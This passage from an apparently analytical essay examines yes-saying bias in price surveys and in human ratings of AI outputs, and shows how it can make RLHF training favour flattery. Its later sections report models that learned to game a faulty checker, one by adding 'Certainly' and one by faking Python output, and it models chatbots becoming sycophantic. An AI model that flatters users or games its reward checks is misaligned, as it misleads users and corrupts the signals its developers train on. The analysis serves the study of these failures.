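These two explanations predict different patterns, which the table shows for the wetland survey. The first case has 20% automatic yeses and accurate stated amounts. The second has no automatic yeses, but everyone asked for an amount names half of what they would pay.

| Price | Accept in a vote (20% automatic yeses) | Name at least this much | Apparent s | Accept in a vote (no automatic yeses) | Name at least this much (everyone halves) | Apparent s |
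|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 60% | 50% | 0.20 | 50% | 20% | 0.38 |
| $100 | 36% | 20% | 0.20 | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |
| $200 | 20% | 0% | 0.20 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

At $100 the two explanations give the same apparent s, so a survey with only that price couldn't separate them. At $200 their predictions differ completely, because underbidding can't explain yes votes at a price nobody would really pay.

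Bateman and colleagues compared formats in a survey of 2,897 people at the Norfolk Broads, an English wetland at risk of flooding from the North Sea. Some people named the extra tax they would pay to prevent flooding, while others voted yes or no on a stated price. In further rounds, the interviewer doubled the price after a yes or halved it after a no, then asked the voters for their maximum. People who named an amount were noticeably uncertain, and some may have bid strategically. Those who voted seemed much less uncertain, although the researchers couldn't rule out that the stated price had influenced them.

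### Anchoring and uncertainty

An unsure respondent may treat the stated price as a clue to what the project is worth, which psychologists call anchoring. If anchoring moves the respondent's own valuation only part of the way towards the price, it can't turn a no into a yes on the first question, though it can change the answer to the next one. Suppose a wetland is worth $40 to someone, and a price of $100 raises that figure to $70. The person still refuses to pay $100, but will accept if the interviewer then asks for $50.

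Follow-up prices could therefore help to separate yea-saying, which leads to more double yeses, from anchoring, which can lead to more mixed answers. Suppose someone who values the wetland at $250 accepts a price of $100 and is then asked to pay $200. If the first price has moved their valuation halfway towards it, to $175, they will refuse. Someone who says yes automatically will accept both prices.

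Surveys that follow up with a second price find inconsistent answers. *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* shows that the values implied by a person's first and second answers are highly correlated but not identical. Herriges and Shogren, in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, propose anchoring on the first price as one explanation. The OECD guide mentions another possibility, that the second price changes how people see the whole question. For example, someone who has just agreed to pay $100 may feel that the interviewer is now haggling.

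A stronger form of anchoring is much harder to tell apart from yea-saying. If people assume the stated price is about right, they will accept it, and a single vote will look exactly like an automatic yes. Bateman and colleagues note that this is more likely when respondents think highly of the interviewer. The best way to distinguish the two is again to ask about a very high price, because people should stop believing the price is about right long before they stop saying yes automatically.

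Uncertainty can also create a gap between the formats. A person who thinks the wetland is worth between $30 and $80 might accept $50 in a vote but cautiously name $30 when asked for an amount. Such uncertainty should add yes votes at mid-range prices but not at $200. Later surveys often ask people who vote yes how sure they are.

The NOAA panel recommended giving undecided people a "would not vote" option. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995), in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*, tested this and found that the option changed neither the split between votes for and against nor the estimated willingness to pay. If undecided people had mostly been voting yes, the yes share should have fallen. The result is less informative about people who say yes out of habit, since they may not feel undecided.

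### Is it just that nobody has to pay?

Another explanation is that people accept prices in surveys because they don't expect to have to pay. Economists call the difference between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) report in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* that earlier meta-analyses found it can distort estimates by a factor of 1.2 to 3.13.

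This problem is different from yea-saying, because it also appears in surveys without a yes/no question. In a test by Boyce and McCollum, published in Bergstrom's *Benefits & Costs Transfer in Natural Resource Planning* (1993), Alaskan hunters bid for permits to hunt bison. Some made real bids and had to send a cashier's cheque in advance, while others only wrote down what they would bid. About two thirds of the replies in the real market contained no positive bid, compared with 28% and 30% in two hypothetical groups. All the hunters named their own amounts, so automatic yeses can't explain the difference. Some of it may reflect the trouble of getting a cheque, since Boyce and McCollum counted blank forms as zero bids.

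Hypothetical bias also does not easily explain why votes yield higher values than stated amounts. Ready and colleagues and Holmes and Kramer used survey questions for both formats, so a general carelessness about imaginary money should have affected both. To explain the difference, it would have to affect votes more strongly. That is possible, since accepting an imaginary bill takes less thought than working out an amount, but this explanation is hard to distinguish from satisficing.

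Carson and Groves reject the idea of hypothetical bias. Many of the experiments behind it compare a real payment with a question that can't affect anything, and they argue that answers to such a question can't be used to judge surveys that might influence a government's decision. Other studies compare surveys with actual donations, but people have reason to exaggerate in the survey and then let others pay. The OECD guide describes a test of this idea by Champ and colleagues, who asked about creating an open space in Boulder County, Colorado. Stated willingness to pay was significantly lower for a compulsory tax than for voluntary contributions. People who say yes automatically would do so under either payment method, so at least some people were responding to incentives.

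Carson and Groves also note that polls taken shortly before elections and referendums predict the results well on average, and that the few direct comparisons between valuation surveys and real referendum votes show a close match. This is the best evidence against a large automatic-yes share. With s = 0.2, a proposal with 50% support would get 60% in a survey, and pollsters would notice an error that large. But voters in a campaign have had weeks to form an opinion, while a survey respondent may first hear of the wetland a few minutes before voting on it. Krosnick found that difficult questions increase acquiescence, so we would expect more of it from the survey respondent. Polls on two candidates are also pairwise comparisons, so they can't show a bias towards yes.

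### Voting for the cause

Some people may ignore the price because they want to show support for the environment. The NOAA panel discussed this as a "warm glow", the satisfaction of backing a good cause. It cited a study in which people would pay as much to save 2,000 migratory birds as to save 200,000. Equal amounts make sense if people are expressing concern for the birds, but make little sense as a valuation of them. The panel also noted that the two numbers may have sounded almost the same, because the survey described the smaller as much less than 1% of all the birds and the larger as about 2%.

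Someone who votes yes to support the cause is responding to the content of the proposal, so the vote isn't acquiescence. It counts towards q, as a lenient rater's approval does. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment in which hypothetical choices overstated people's willingness to pay for a wildlife campaign but not for an ordinary voucher. Automatic yea-saying shouldn't depend on whether the proposal is noble, so this difference points to a wish to look or feel good. The participants also chose between options instead of answering yes or no.

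The evidence of yea-saying is therefore stronger for food safety and clinic computers than for birds and wetlands. Safer food mostly benefits the buyer, and a computer system is a business purchase, so neither offers much of a cause to support. For environmental projects, a plain vote can't separate yea-saying from support for the cause. Blamey later tried to address this with answer options that let people support a project while refusing its price.

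### Yes shares at the highest prices

Automatic yeses should be easiest to find at the highest prices, because underbidding, uncertainty and the milder kinds of anchoring all predict few yeses there. Whitehead and colleagues collected 120 data sets from 51 articles published between 1990 and 2022. On average, 35% of people said yes at a little over half of the highest price, and 23% said yes at close to the highest price. Economists call it a fat tail when at least about 20% of people accept the highest price.

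Under the formula, the yes share can never fall below s, however high the price. If s is the same at every price, these figures therefore limit its average across the data sets to about 23%. It is probably much lower, because the yes share was still falling near the top of the list and some people may really have been willing to pay that much. The votes alone are consistent with an s of 0.2, which would mean that only about 4% of people truly accepted the top price, or an s of 0.05, which would mean that about 19% did.

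The choice of method greatly affects the final estimate. Whitehead and colleagues first tried six methods on a textbook example in which the yes share falls steadily from 91% to 2%, and all six gave averages between $18 and $21. On the real data sets, the lower-bound method averaged 332. Joining the yes shares with straight lines and continuing down to zero gave 533, while fitting a curve or a single straight line gave more than 1,000. The data sets mix several currencies, so only the relative sizes of these figures are meaningful. The methods disagree largely because they make different assumptions about people who accept the highest price, the group in which automatic yeses would be most concentrated.

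Researchers could learn more by raising the price further, because real willingness to pay must eventually run out, while automatic yeses would continue. In the wetland example, 20% would say yes at $200 and 20% would still say yes at $20,000. Bateman and colleagues warn, however, that people may stop believing in a survey if its prices seem unrealistic. Approval labels have no price to raise, but a developer can look for automatic yeses by asking raters to judge a plainly useless answer.

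## Do people who judge AI outputs say yes too readily?

People who check AI outputs accept many wrong ones, and people who train robots reward them more often than they punish them. Both habits resemble acquiescence, but people can also respond this way because they trust the AI, want to encourage the robot, or make a mistake. Nobody seems to have separated these causes.

### Checking an AI's figures

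*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test with plainly bad answers. The researchers showed tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions to 2,784 Americans who do small paid tasks online. Each screen gave a value for one year and type of emissions "according to the AI" and asked "Is this correct?", with "Correct" and "Incorrect" as the options. The researchers had in fact prepared the values themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong and what kind of mistake each contained.

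Everyone judged the same ten tables. The values in the first three were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether a good or bad start would affect later judgments, but it made no real difference. The results come from the other seven tables, three with correct values and four with wrong ones. How often people accepted a value depended heavily on what they needed to know to judge it.

| Value shown | Right answer | Share who said "Correct" |
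|---|---|---|
| Contains a slip, such as two swapped digits | Incorrect | 18% |
| Comes from the wrong year or type of emissions | Incorrect | About 23% |
| Breaks the rules on which emissions count | Incorrect | 69% |
| Is right, but only a specialist would see why | Correct | 21% |

If each of the four wrong values had a different kind of mistake, people accepted about a third of them. Overall accuracy was about 67%, so they must also have rejected about a third of the right values. They therefore said "Correct" for about 48% of the values, when 43% were correct. This small lean towards yes depends on the choice of tables. Without the table that 69% of people wrongly accepted, they would have said "Correct" 44% of the time when half the values were correct, which is a lean towards no.

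The table also puts an upper limit on how common automatic yeses were. Someone who says yes automatically accepts any value, so s can't be above 18% for the value with the slip or above 21% for the difficult right one. But s may be much lower, since some people probably overlooked the slip. Most survey estimates, at 5% to 15%, are below both limits.

Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they chose "Incorrect", while the others only had to click. Having to type made people choose "Incorrect" less often, so they accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68% for those who had to type and 66% for the others, but this small difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for people's age, attitudes and time spent on the task.

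This looks like satisficing rather than a preference for yes. People leaned towards the answer that took less work, and they would presumably have rejected more values if "Correct" had required the typing instead. A company that asks chatbot users to explain a thumbs-down but not a thumbs-up should likewise expect fewer thumbs-down ratings.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a short survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong values than sceptics did. Sceptics also rejected more right values, but they were more accurate overall. Some of this link could come from acquiescence. If most of the survey's statements praised AI, people who tend to agree with any statement would score as favourable to AI and would also accept more of the AI's values.

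Half of the participants could also win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no meaningful effect, much as Hill and Roberts found when they paid for correct survey answers. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. Accuracy varied a lot from table to table, which suggests that few people clicked through without reading.

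### Other reasons to accept a wrong value

Raters who accept a wrong value may have missed the mistake, trusted the AI over their own reading, or said yes out of habit. Only those who said yes out of habit would also say yes to the reversed question, "Is this incorrect?"

Beck and colleagues only asked whether the value was correct, so their results can't show how many of the yes answers came from a habit of agreeing. A direct test would randomly assign raters to be asked either whether an AI answer is good or whether the same answer is bad. We found no study that did this.

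Trust is a serious alternative explanation, because people also follow an AI's advice when they aren't answering a yes/no question. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made simulated hiring decisions. Their choices showed little bias without AI recommendations, but they followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. Beck and colleagues had no comparison group that read the tables without a suggestion, so they couldn't measure how many mistakes people would have made on their own.

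The way a screen presents a suggestion also affects whether people accept it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people's labels overlapped much more with an AI's labels when they had seen the AI's labels first. All five people judging an item were also more likely to agree when the AI's labels were already filled in. Leaving a label in place takes no effort, so the effect may reflect satisficing as well as trust.

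People don't always go along with the AI, however. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) examined how people labelled ambiguous videos that an AI had already divided into labelled segments. They left only 24% of the segments unchanged. They relabelled half and moved the start or end of nearly two thirds, but didn't delete any. Editing lets people disagree with part of a suggestion. A rater with only two buttons has to approve or reject the whole answer, and someone who thinks it is mostly fine may well approve it out of leniency rather than acquiescence.

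### One greeting, three scores

Some raters may not have a settled opinion about the answer. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who contradicted themselves in two collections of human ratings. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a request to a chatbot is, both on scales that go up to 100. One person in PRISM gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help.

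Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Overall, 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. For the median rater, 56% of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The two PRISM figures can both be true only if a minority of raters supplied many of the consistent pairs.

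Some inconsistency may reflect real differences between the items, especially in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. But this does not easily explain every case. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0.

Inconsistent ratings and automatic yeses both make it harder to tell good answers from bad ones, but only automatic yeses raise approval of both. For example, raters might normally approve a bad answer 10% of the time and a good answer 90% of the time. If they decide a fifth of their judgments by tossing a coin, approval rises to 18% for the bad answer and falls to 82% for the good one. If they instead say yes automatically a fifth of the time, approval rises to 28% for the bad answer and 92% for the good one.

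Krosnick found that people who were unsure of their opinions acquiesced no more than others, so the survey evidence gives little reason to expect people without a settled opinion to say yes by default.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters scored requests an average of 13 points less harmful than the more consistent raters did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 19% of requests. A habit of agreeing should, if anything, raise harm scores, so the lower scores look more like leniency. They could also be a side effect of the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

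Ghafouri and colleagues also studied wording, but they reworded the request that people were judging, not the question people were asked about it, so this didn't test for acquiescence.

### Rewarding a robot that can't bake yet

Long before today's chatbots, researchers noticed that people leaned towards approval when training simulated robots with rewards and punishments. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie tried actions such as picking up the flour or putting the eggs in the oven. People could drag the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one.

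On average, about 70% of each person's messages were positive. Most people already favoured positive messages in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so her progress doesn't explain this. Several participants believed she would learn better from encouragement. Others may have given up on negative messages because she didn't visibly react to them.

Fifteen of the 18 people also rewarded the empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf, apparently as a hint for Sophie to pick it up. The learning program couldn't interpret hints, so it treated the reward as approval of what she had already done. A user who presses thumbs-up to mean "carry on like this" could cause the same confusion in a chatbot's training data.

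Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found an even stronger lean toward reward when they re-examined earlier experiments in which 46 people trained programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more reward than punishment, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs failed to clear ten lines a game, and many of these averaged less than one, yet their trainers gave them more reward than punishment.

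This generosity can ruin training if the program is built to collect as much reward as possible over time. In a maze, for example, a robot's training run might end when it reaches the exit. If walking in a circle earns slightly more reward than punishment on each lap, the robot can collect more by circling forever than by leaving. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

How serious the problem is depends on the discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1. Each further step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by γ. A steady reward of r per step is therefore worth:

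r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, circling is worth 50 points, so the robot will leave only if the route to the exit is worth more. With γ = 1, the value of circling is unlimited, so no finite reward at the exit can exceed it. With γ = 0, only the next reward affects the robot's choice, so the trainer can guide it one step at a time.

Knox and Stone first tested this on the reward patterns of the 19 people who had trained the car. With γ = 1, all 19 patterns led to the worst possible performance, even though the program collected more predicted reward than with γ = 0. They then had 42 people train a robot in a small maze online, each with one of five values of γ. The robot reached the exit less often with each higher value.

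Only two thirds of these trainers gave mostly rewards, perhaps because some of them noticed that praise wasn't working. One reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. Even so, 35 of the 42 sets of rewards contained a loop that would have been worth repeating forever with γ = 1. Half of the people who mostly punished the robot also created such a loop. In a follow-up, *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone found that the generally positive rewards people give cause problems even in tasks with no end point.

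A chatbot trained only to raise the single score it receives for each answer can't gain more reward by repeating a rewarded action. That could change if developers add up approval over a whole conversation, because the chatbot would then gain by prolonging a pleasant conversation.

These trainers weren't showing acquiescence in the survey sense, because nobody was asking them questions. Encouragement seems a better explanation, and a small recent experiment supports it. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot trying to move a soft toy. Half of the recordings showed it failing, but people generally gave more positive than negative feedback, with an average ratio of 1.7 to 1 for a robot with a plain face and 2.7 to 1 for one with a cute face. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance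 (p = 0.061). Some participants encouraged the robot as they watched, and one remarked that it was "trying his best".

### Who presses thumbs-up

Rating a chatbot's answers with a thumbs up or down is optional, and people rarely do it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google between March and May 2025. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and these ratings came from 2% of conversations. The share of turns rated was still several times the rate at which Meta's users gave hearts. Nam and colleagues think people have too little motivation to interrupt their work.

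Users who click a rating button often choose thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports ratings from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, in samples of nearly 43,000 per month. Thumbs-up accounted for 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. According to the study, people choose whether to give these ratings, and the conversations they rate may not be typical.

Typed feedback tends to be much less positive. In the Google logs, about 7% of turns expressed negative sentiment and only 1% positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in just 1.25% of users' messages and explains that satisfied users often end the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that positive feedback was rare in two collections of real chats, while negative feedback was common in later messages. Users have a practical reason to complain about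 a bad answer, because the next one might be better, but they have no such reason to express thanks for a good one.

The share of positive feedback therefore depends on which users respond. Suppose 60% of answers satisfy the user, and nobody approves automatically. If satisfied users click 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 0.5% of the time, 10,000 answers will get 60 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, which is 75% approval. If annoyance raises the click rate of dissatisfied users to 2%, there will be 80 thumbs-down, and approval will fall to 43% even though just as many users are satisfied. Claude's approval rate of about 75% could therefore occur without any acquiescence, and by itself it doesn't show how many users were satisfied.

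The people who click could still be more prone to yes-saying than those who don't. In Mercer's survey, extreme yea-sayers were more common among people who agreed to give their name and address, and people who agree to such requests may also be more willing to give feedback when an app prompts them. Acquiescence is more likely with a pop-up reading "Was this helpful?", which is a yes/no question, than with an ordinary thumbs-up button under the answer.

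## When does a tendency to say yes change what a model learns?

In a price survey, automatic yeses inflate the estimated value because economists calculate it from the share of people who say yes. Chatbot training, by contrast, depends mostly on how much more approval one answer gets than another answer to the same prompt. Automatic yeses therefore change what the model learns mainly when some answers get more of them than others.

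### The same automatic-yes share for every answer

Suppose 70% of people would approve a correcting answer to the café owner on content, and 50% would approve a flattering one. If s is 0.2 for both, the observed approval rates are 76% and 60%. The correcting answer still wins, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 16. In general:

P_A − P_B = (1 − s)(q_A − q_B)

As long as s is below 1 and the same for both answers, it can't reverse their order.

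Some training methods also subtract whatever the answers' scores have in common. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A uniform rate of false approvals raises the average too, so it cancels out (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). Their paper, *Checking the Checkers*, reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, which are programs or models that mark answers right or wrong during training.

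Automatic approval weakens the training signal. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) measure the signal's strength by J, the share of good answers that a checker approves minus the share of bad ones it approves. If a rater says yes automatically with probability s and otherwise judges perfectly, J equals 1 − s. In their mathematical model, bad answers die out whenever J is above zero, and errors only change how long this takes. If all the errors are false approvals, as they are for this rater, the time needed to make bad answers very rare is proportional to 1/√J. Training would take about 12% longer with an s of 0.2 than with a perfect rater, and about 41% longer with an s of 0.5.

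In practice, developers stop training after a limited number of steps, so slower learning can leave them with a worse model. In a coding experiment by Rad and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, a model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false approvals, the kind of error that acquiescence produces.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models to write short programs, and inverted all the test results for a random share of prompts. With up to 20% of prompts inverted, the average score stayed within one point of normal training, although the uncertainty range at 20% included a loss of almost three points. Inverting the results of individual answers seemed to do more harm. At a rate of 10%, it lowered one model's best score by about four points,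 but this result comes from only two runs. Inversion creates false rejections as well as false approvals, so these experiments only roughly imitate acquiescence. If a rater approves every answer in a group, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from that group.

An s that is the same for all answers to a prompt can still do harm if it differs between prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that a model of limited size can't improve on every prompt at once, so training has to trade some prompts off against others. In one of the paper's training runs, 27 of 100 test examples ended with a worse loss than they started with. Suppose the better answer to a medical question has a true lead of 30 points, and the better answer to a style question has a true lead of 20. If s is 0.5 on the medical question and zero on the style question, the observed leads are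 15 and 20 points, and a model that can improve on only one of the questions will improve on the style question.

Whitfill and Slocum's solution comes from the price surveys. They asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected amounts for more than 25,000 pairs. The raters named a sum instead of accepting or refusing a price, so they couldn't say yes out of habit. But they didn't have to pay, so hypothetical bias could still affect the amounts.

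### When some answers attract more automatic yeses

The ranking can reverse if s depends on the answer. Suppose the correcting answer still has a true approval rate of 70%, and its s is 0.1. Its observed rate is then 73%. The flattering answer has a true rate of only 50%, but an s of 0.5 raises its observed rate to 75%, which is higher than the correcting answer's.

The condition for this reversal is easiest to see from the people who disapprove. A "no" requires someone who answers on content and dislikes the answer, so the share of noes is (1 − s)(1 − q). The flattering answer (F) beats the correcting one (C) when it gets fewer noes:

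(1 − s_F)(1 − q_F) < (1 − s_C)(1 − q_C)

The right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. The left-hand side is (1 − s_F) × 0.5, which falls below 0.27 once s_F is above 0.46. The table shows how this threshold changes when the flattering answer is better or worse and the correcting answer stays the same.

| True approval of the flattering answer | Automatic-yes share it needs to win |
|---|---|
| 69% | 0.13 |
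| 65% | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.61 |

Most survey estimates of s are between 0.05 and 0.15, so 0.46 would be unusually high. A more realistic guide is the extra 7 points or so of bias that Hill and Roberts found for fake headlines that suited the respondent's politics. If s is 0.10 for the correcting answer and 0.17 for the flattering one, the flattering answer can overcome a true deficit of about 2.5 points. A bias of this size would change which answer wins only when the two are nearly tied. Near-ties may be common in training, though, because the competing answers often come from the same model and differ only slightly.

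Several features of an answer could plausibly raise s, but the evidence for each is indirect. Raters may look less for faults when an answer is warm, or when it is confident and gives them no doubts to follow up. If people acquiesce to save effort, they should also say yes automatically more often to claims that are hard to check, and Krosnick found more acquiescence on difficult questions. But Beck and colleagues found that people rejected most of the correct values that only a specialist could confirm, so this can't be assumed.

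Each of these features could also raise q, since a rater who approves an answer for its kindness is responding to its content. The model learns the same thing either way, but reversing the question would reveal only the automatic yeses.

### From a small lead to a large change in behaviour

Training can magnify even a two-point lead in approval. A common reward is the log-odds of approval, r = ln(P / (1 − P)). Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) give a reason for this choice in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. They prove that the penalty for predicting thumbs-up and thumbs-down with this reward is always larger than the penalty in a standard method for learning from comparisons, so reducing the first also limits the second.

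Developers usually train the model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its starting point. If training finds the best possible balance, the probability of answer y to prompt x becomes:

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(βr(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base is the starting model, β sets how much weight training gives the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The flattering answer has a reward of 1.099 and the correcting one 0.995, a difference of 0.104. With β = 10, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^1.04, or about 2.8. A model that flattered 20% of the time before training would do so about 41% of the time afterward.

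| β | Everyone answers on content | s = 0.2 for both answers | s = 0.5 for flattering, 0.1 for correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 22% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 25% |
| 10 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 41% |
| 30 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 85% |

The second and third columns barely differ, while in the last column harder training makes the model more sycophantic. A β of 10 is a common setting, which many methods express as a weight of 1/β, or 0.1, on the penalty for drifting.

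The effect shrinks, and can disappear, when approval is only part of the reward. If approval has a weight of 0.3 and the other signals are neutral, the effective β falls from 10 to 3, and flattery rises only to 25%. If the remaining weight of 0.7 goes to a helpfulness score that is just 0.045 higher for the correcting answer, flattery no longer has an advantage.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

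In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared uniform and answer-dependent errors experimentally. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, starting with a perfect checker and deliberately adding errors. When the checker approved a random 20% of wrong answers, which corresponds to an s of 0.2 for every answer, the models learned more slowly but ended at a similar level.

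They then made the checker approve any answer that contained a particular word. With "Certainly" as the word, the model learned to begin its answers that way. Its working stayed mostly correct, but its accuracy stopped improving too early, because once every answer earned full marks, the model had nothing more to learn from them. With "python", it learned to write what looked like code and an invented output, and it lost the ability to do the sums. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker.

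A chatbot can add warmth to a correct answer, just as it can add "Certainly". Agreeing with the café owner is more like "python", because an answer can't endorse her plan and also tell her that the village is too small. We therefore expect automatic approval of agreement to do more damage than automatic approval of a friendly tone.

These were extreme cases, equivalent to an s of 1 for answers with the word and zero for the rest. When the checker gave false approval only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. That is reassuring about the milder differences likely among human raters, but this checker always approved correct answers. People often disapprove of a good correction, which makes it easier for a falsely approved answer to score higher.

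A low error rate at the start of training did not guarantee safety, because the models could learn to produce the answers that the checker got wrong. Likewise, a small s measured on today's answers could grow as the model shifts towards answers that people approve without thinking.

### Learning from one label at a time

Most users rate a single answer, so developers rarely get two ratings for the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization for such data. Its name comes from two psychologists whose theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO doesn't need a separate reward model. It starts from how much training has changed the probability of an answer:

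r = ln(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x))

It then compares r with a reference point z₀, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. Each label contributes a value:

- Thumbs-up: λ_yes · σ(c(r − z₀))
- Thumbs-down: λ_no · σ(c(z₀ − r))

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The parameter c sets how quickly it flattens, and the two λs are weights. Training maximizes the total value, so it raises the probability of approved answers and lowers that of rejected ones.

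If many people rate the same answer and a share P approve, the upward and downward pushes balance when λ_yes · P = λ_no · (1 − P), which is at 50% approval if the weights are equal. KTO therefore compares each answer's approval rate with a fixed threshold, whereas GRPO compares the answer with others to the same prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend weights that give all the yeses together between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the noes. If the totals are equal, the threshold is the average approval rate in the whole data set. A uniform s then does little harm, because it raises the threshold along with the answers' approval rates.

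Differences in s between prompts don't cancel out. The table shows two prompts, each with a strong and a weak answer that people rate equally often. The threshold is the average approval rate, 68%.

| Prompt | Answer | True approval | s | Observed approval | Direction of KTO's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | 70% | 0 | 70% | Up |
| A | Weak | 50% | 0 | 50% | Down |
| B | Strong | 70% | 0.4 | 82% | Up |
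| B | Weak | 50% | 0.4 | 70% | Up |

KTO treats the weak answer to B exactly like the strong answer to A. But the probabilities of the two answers to B must add up to 100%, so KTO can't raise both, and the strong answer still gains at the expense of the weak one. If the two began equally common and training reaches its optimum, then with the usual c of 0.1 the strong answer ends up about seven times as likely as the weak one, roughly in proportion to their margins of 14 and 2 points above the bar. On prompt A, under the same conditions, the weak answer disappears altogether. The model still favors the strong answer on both prompts, but it learns to avoid weak answers less firmly where people say yes more freely.

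The policy formula with β doesn't have this problem if prompts differ only by a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards. The constant multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, so dividing by Z(x) cancels it. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's values change under such a shift if z₀ stays fixed. In practice, KTO estimates one z₀ for a whole batch, with no adjustment for the prompt or the user.

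Differences between users cancel on average if yes-prone users are equally likely to see each kind of answer, but they may not be. Suppose half of users have an s of 0.4 and the other half have an s of 0, and the yes-prone half rate 80% of the flattering answers but only 20% of the correcting ones. The average s is then 0.32 for flattering answers and 0.08 for correcting ones. With true rates of 50% and 70%, the observed rates are 66% and about 72%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to about 6, even though no individual user has a higher s for flattering answers. With only one rated answer per prompt, the model has to generalise across users and would learn this distorted pattern.

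A method that Jung and colleagues developed for a different problem partly corrects this. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-ups will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-downs from coding prompts. So they give a thumbs-down more weight if its prompt resembles those that usually get a thumbs-up. With perfect weights, the best-fitting reward is the answer's log-odds of approval minus the log-odds of the average approval for that prompt. For prompt B, this gives the strong answer a reward of 0.36 and the weak one −0.31, so the weak answer no longer counts as good. But the weights depend only on the prompt, so they can't correct an s that differs between users or between answers.

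KTO also gives little weight to a label when training has already made the answer far more or far less likely, because σ flattens at both ends. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this lets KTO ignore some mislabelled examples. It might discount an occasional careless thumbs-up, but it would treat a steady surplus of yeses for agreeable answers as a real preference.

In the researchers' experiments, KTO matched or beat a standard method that learns from comparisons, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But they mostly created the yes/no labels from comparisons, by giving each winner a "yes" and each loser a "no". Labels made this way can't include automatic yeses, so the results can't show how automatic yeses affect KTO.

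### When the reward favours agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out in general when training on a reward makes a model agree more with users' errors. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and set A to 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Under the policy formula with β, the change in the share of agreeing answers is:

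change = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(βr) than correcting ones. It and Z, the average of e^(βr), both refer to the answers that the starting model would give. If p is the share of agreeing answers at the start, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) for agreeing and correcting answers, this becomes:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

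In the café example with β = 10, p is 0.2, m₁ is 59,049 and m₀ is about 20,900, which makes Z about 28,500. The change is 21 percentage points, which matches the earlier rise from 20% to 41%. Because of the factor p(1 − p), the change is small when a model almost never flatters. With the same rewards, a model that started out flattering 1% of the time would reach only about 3%.

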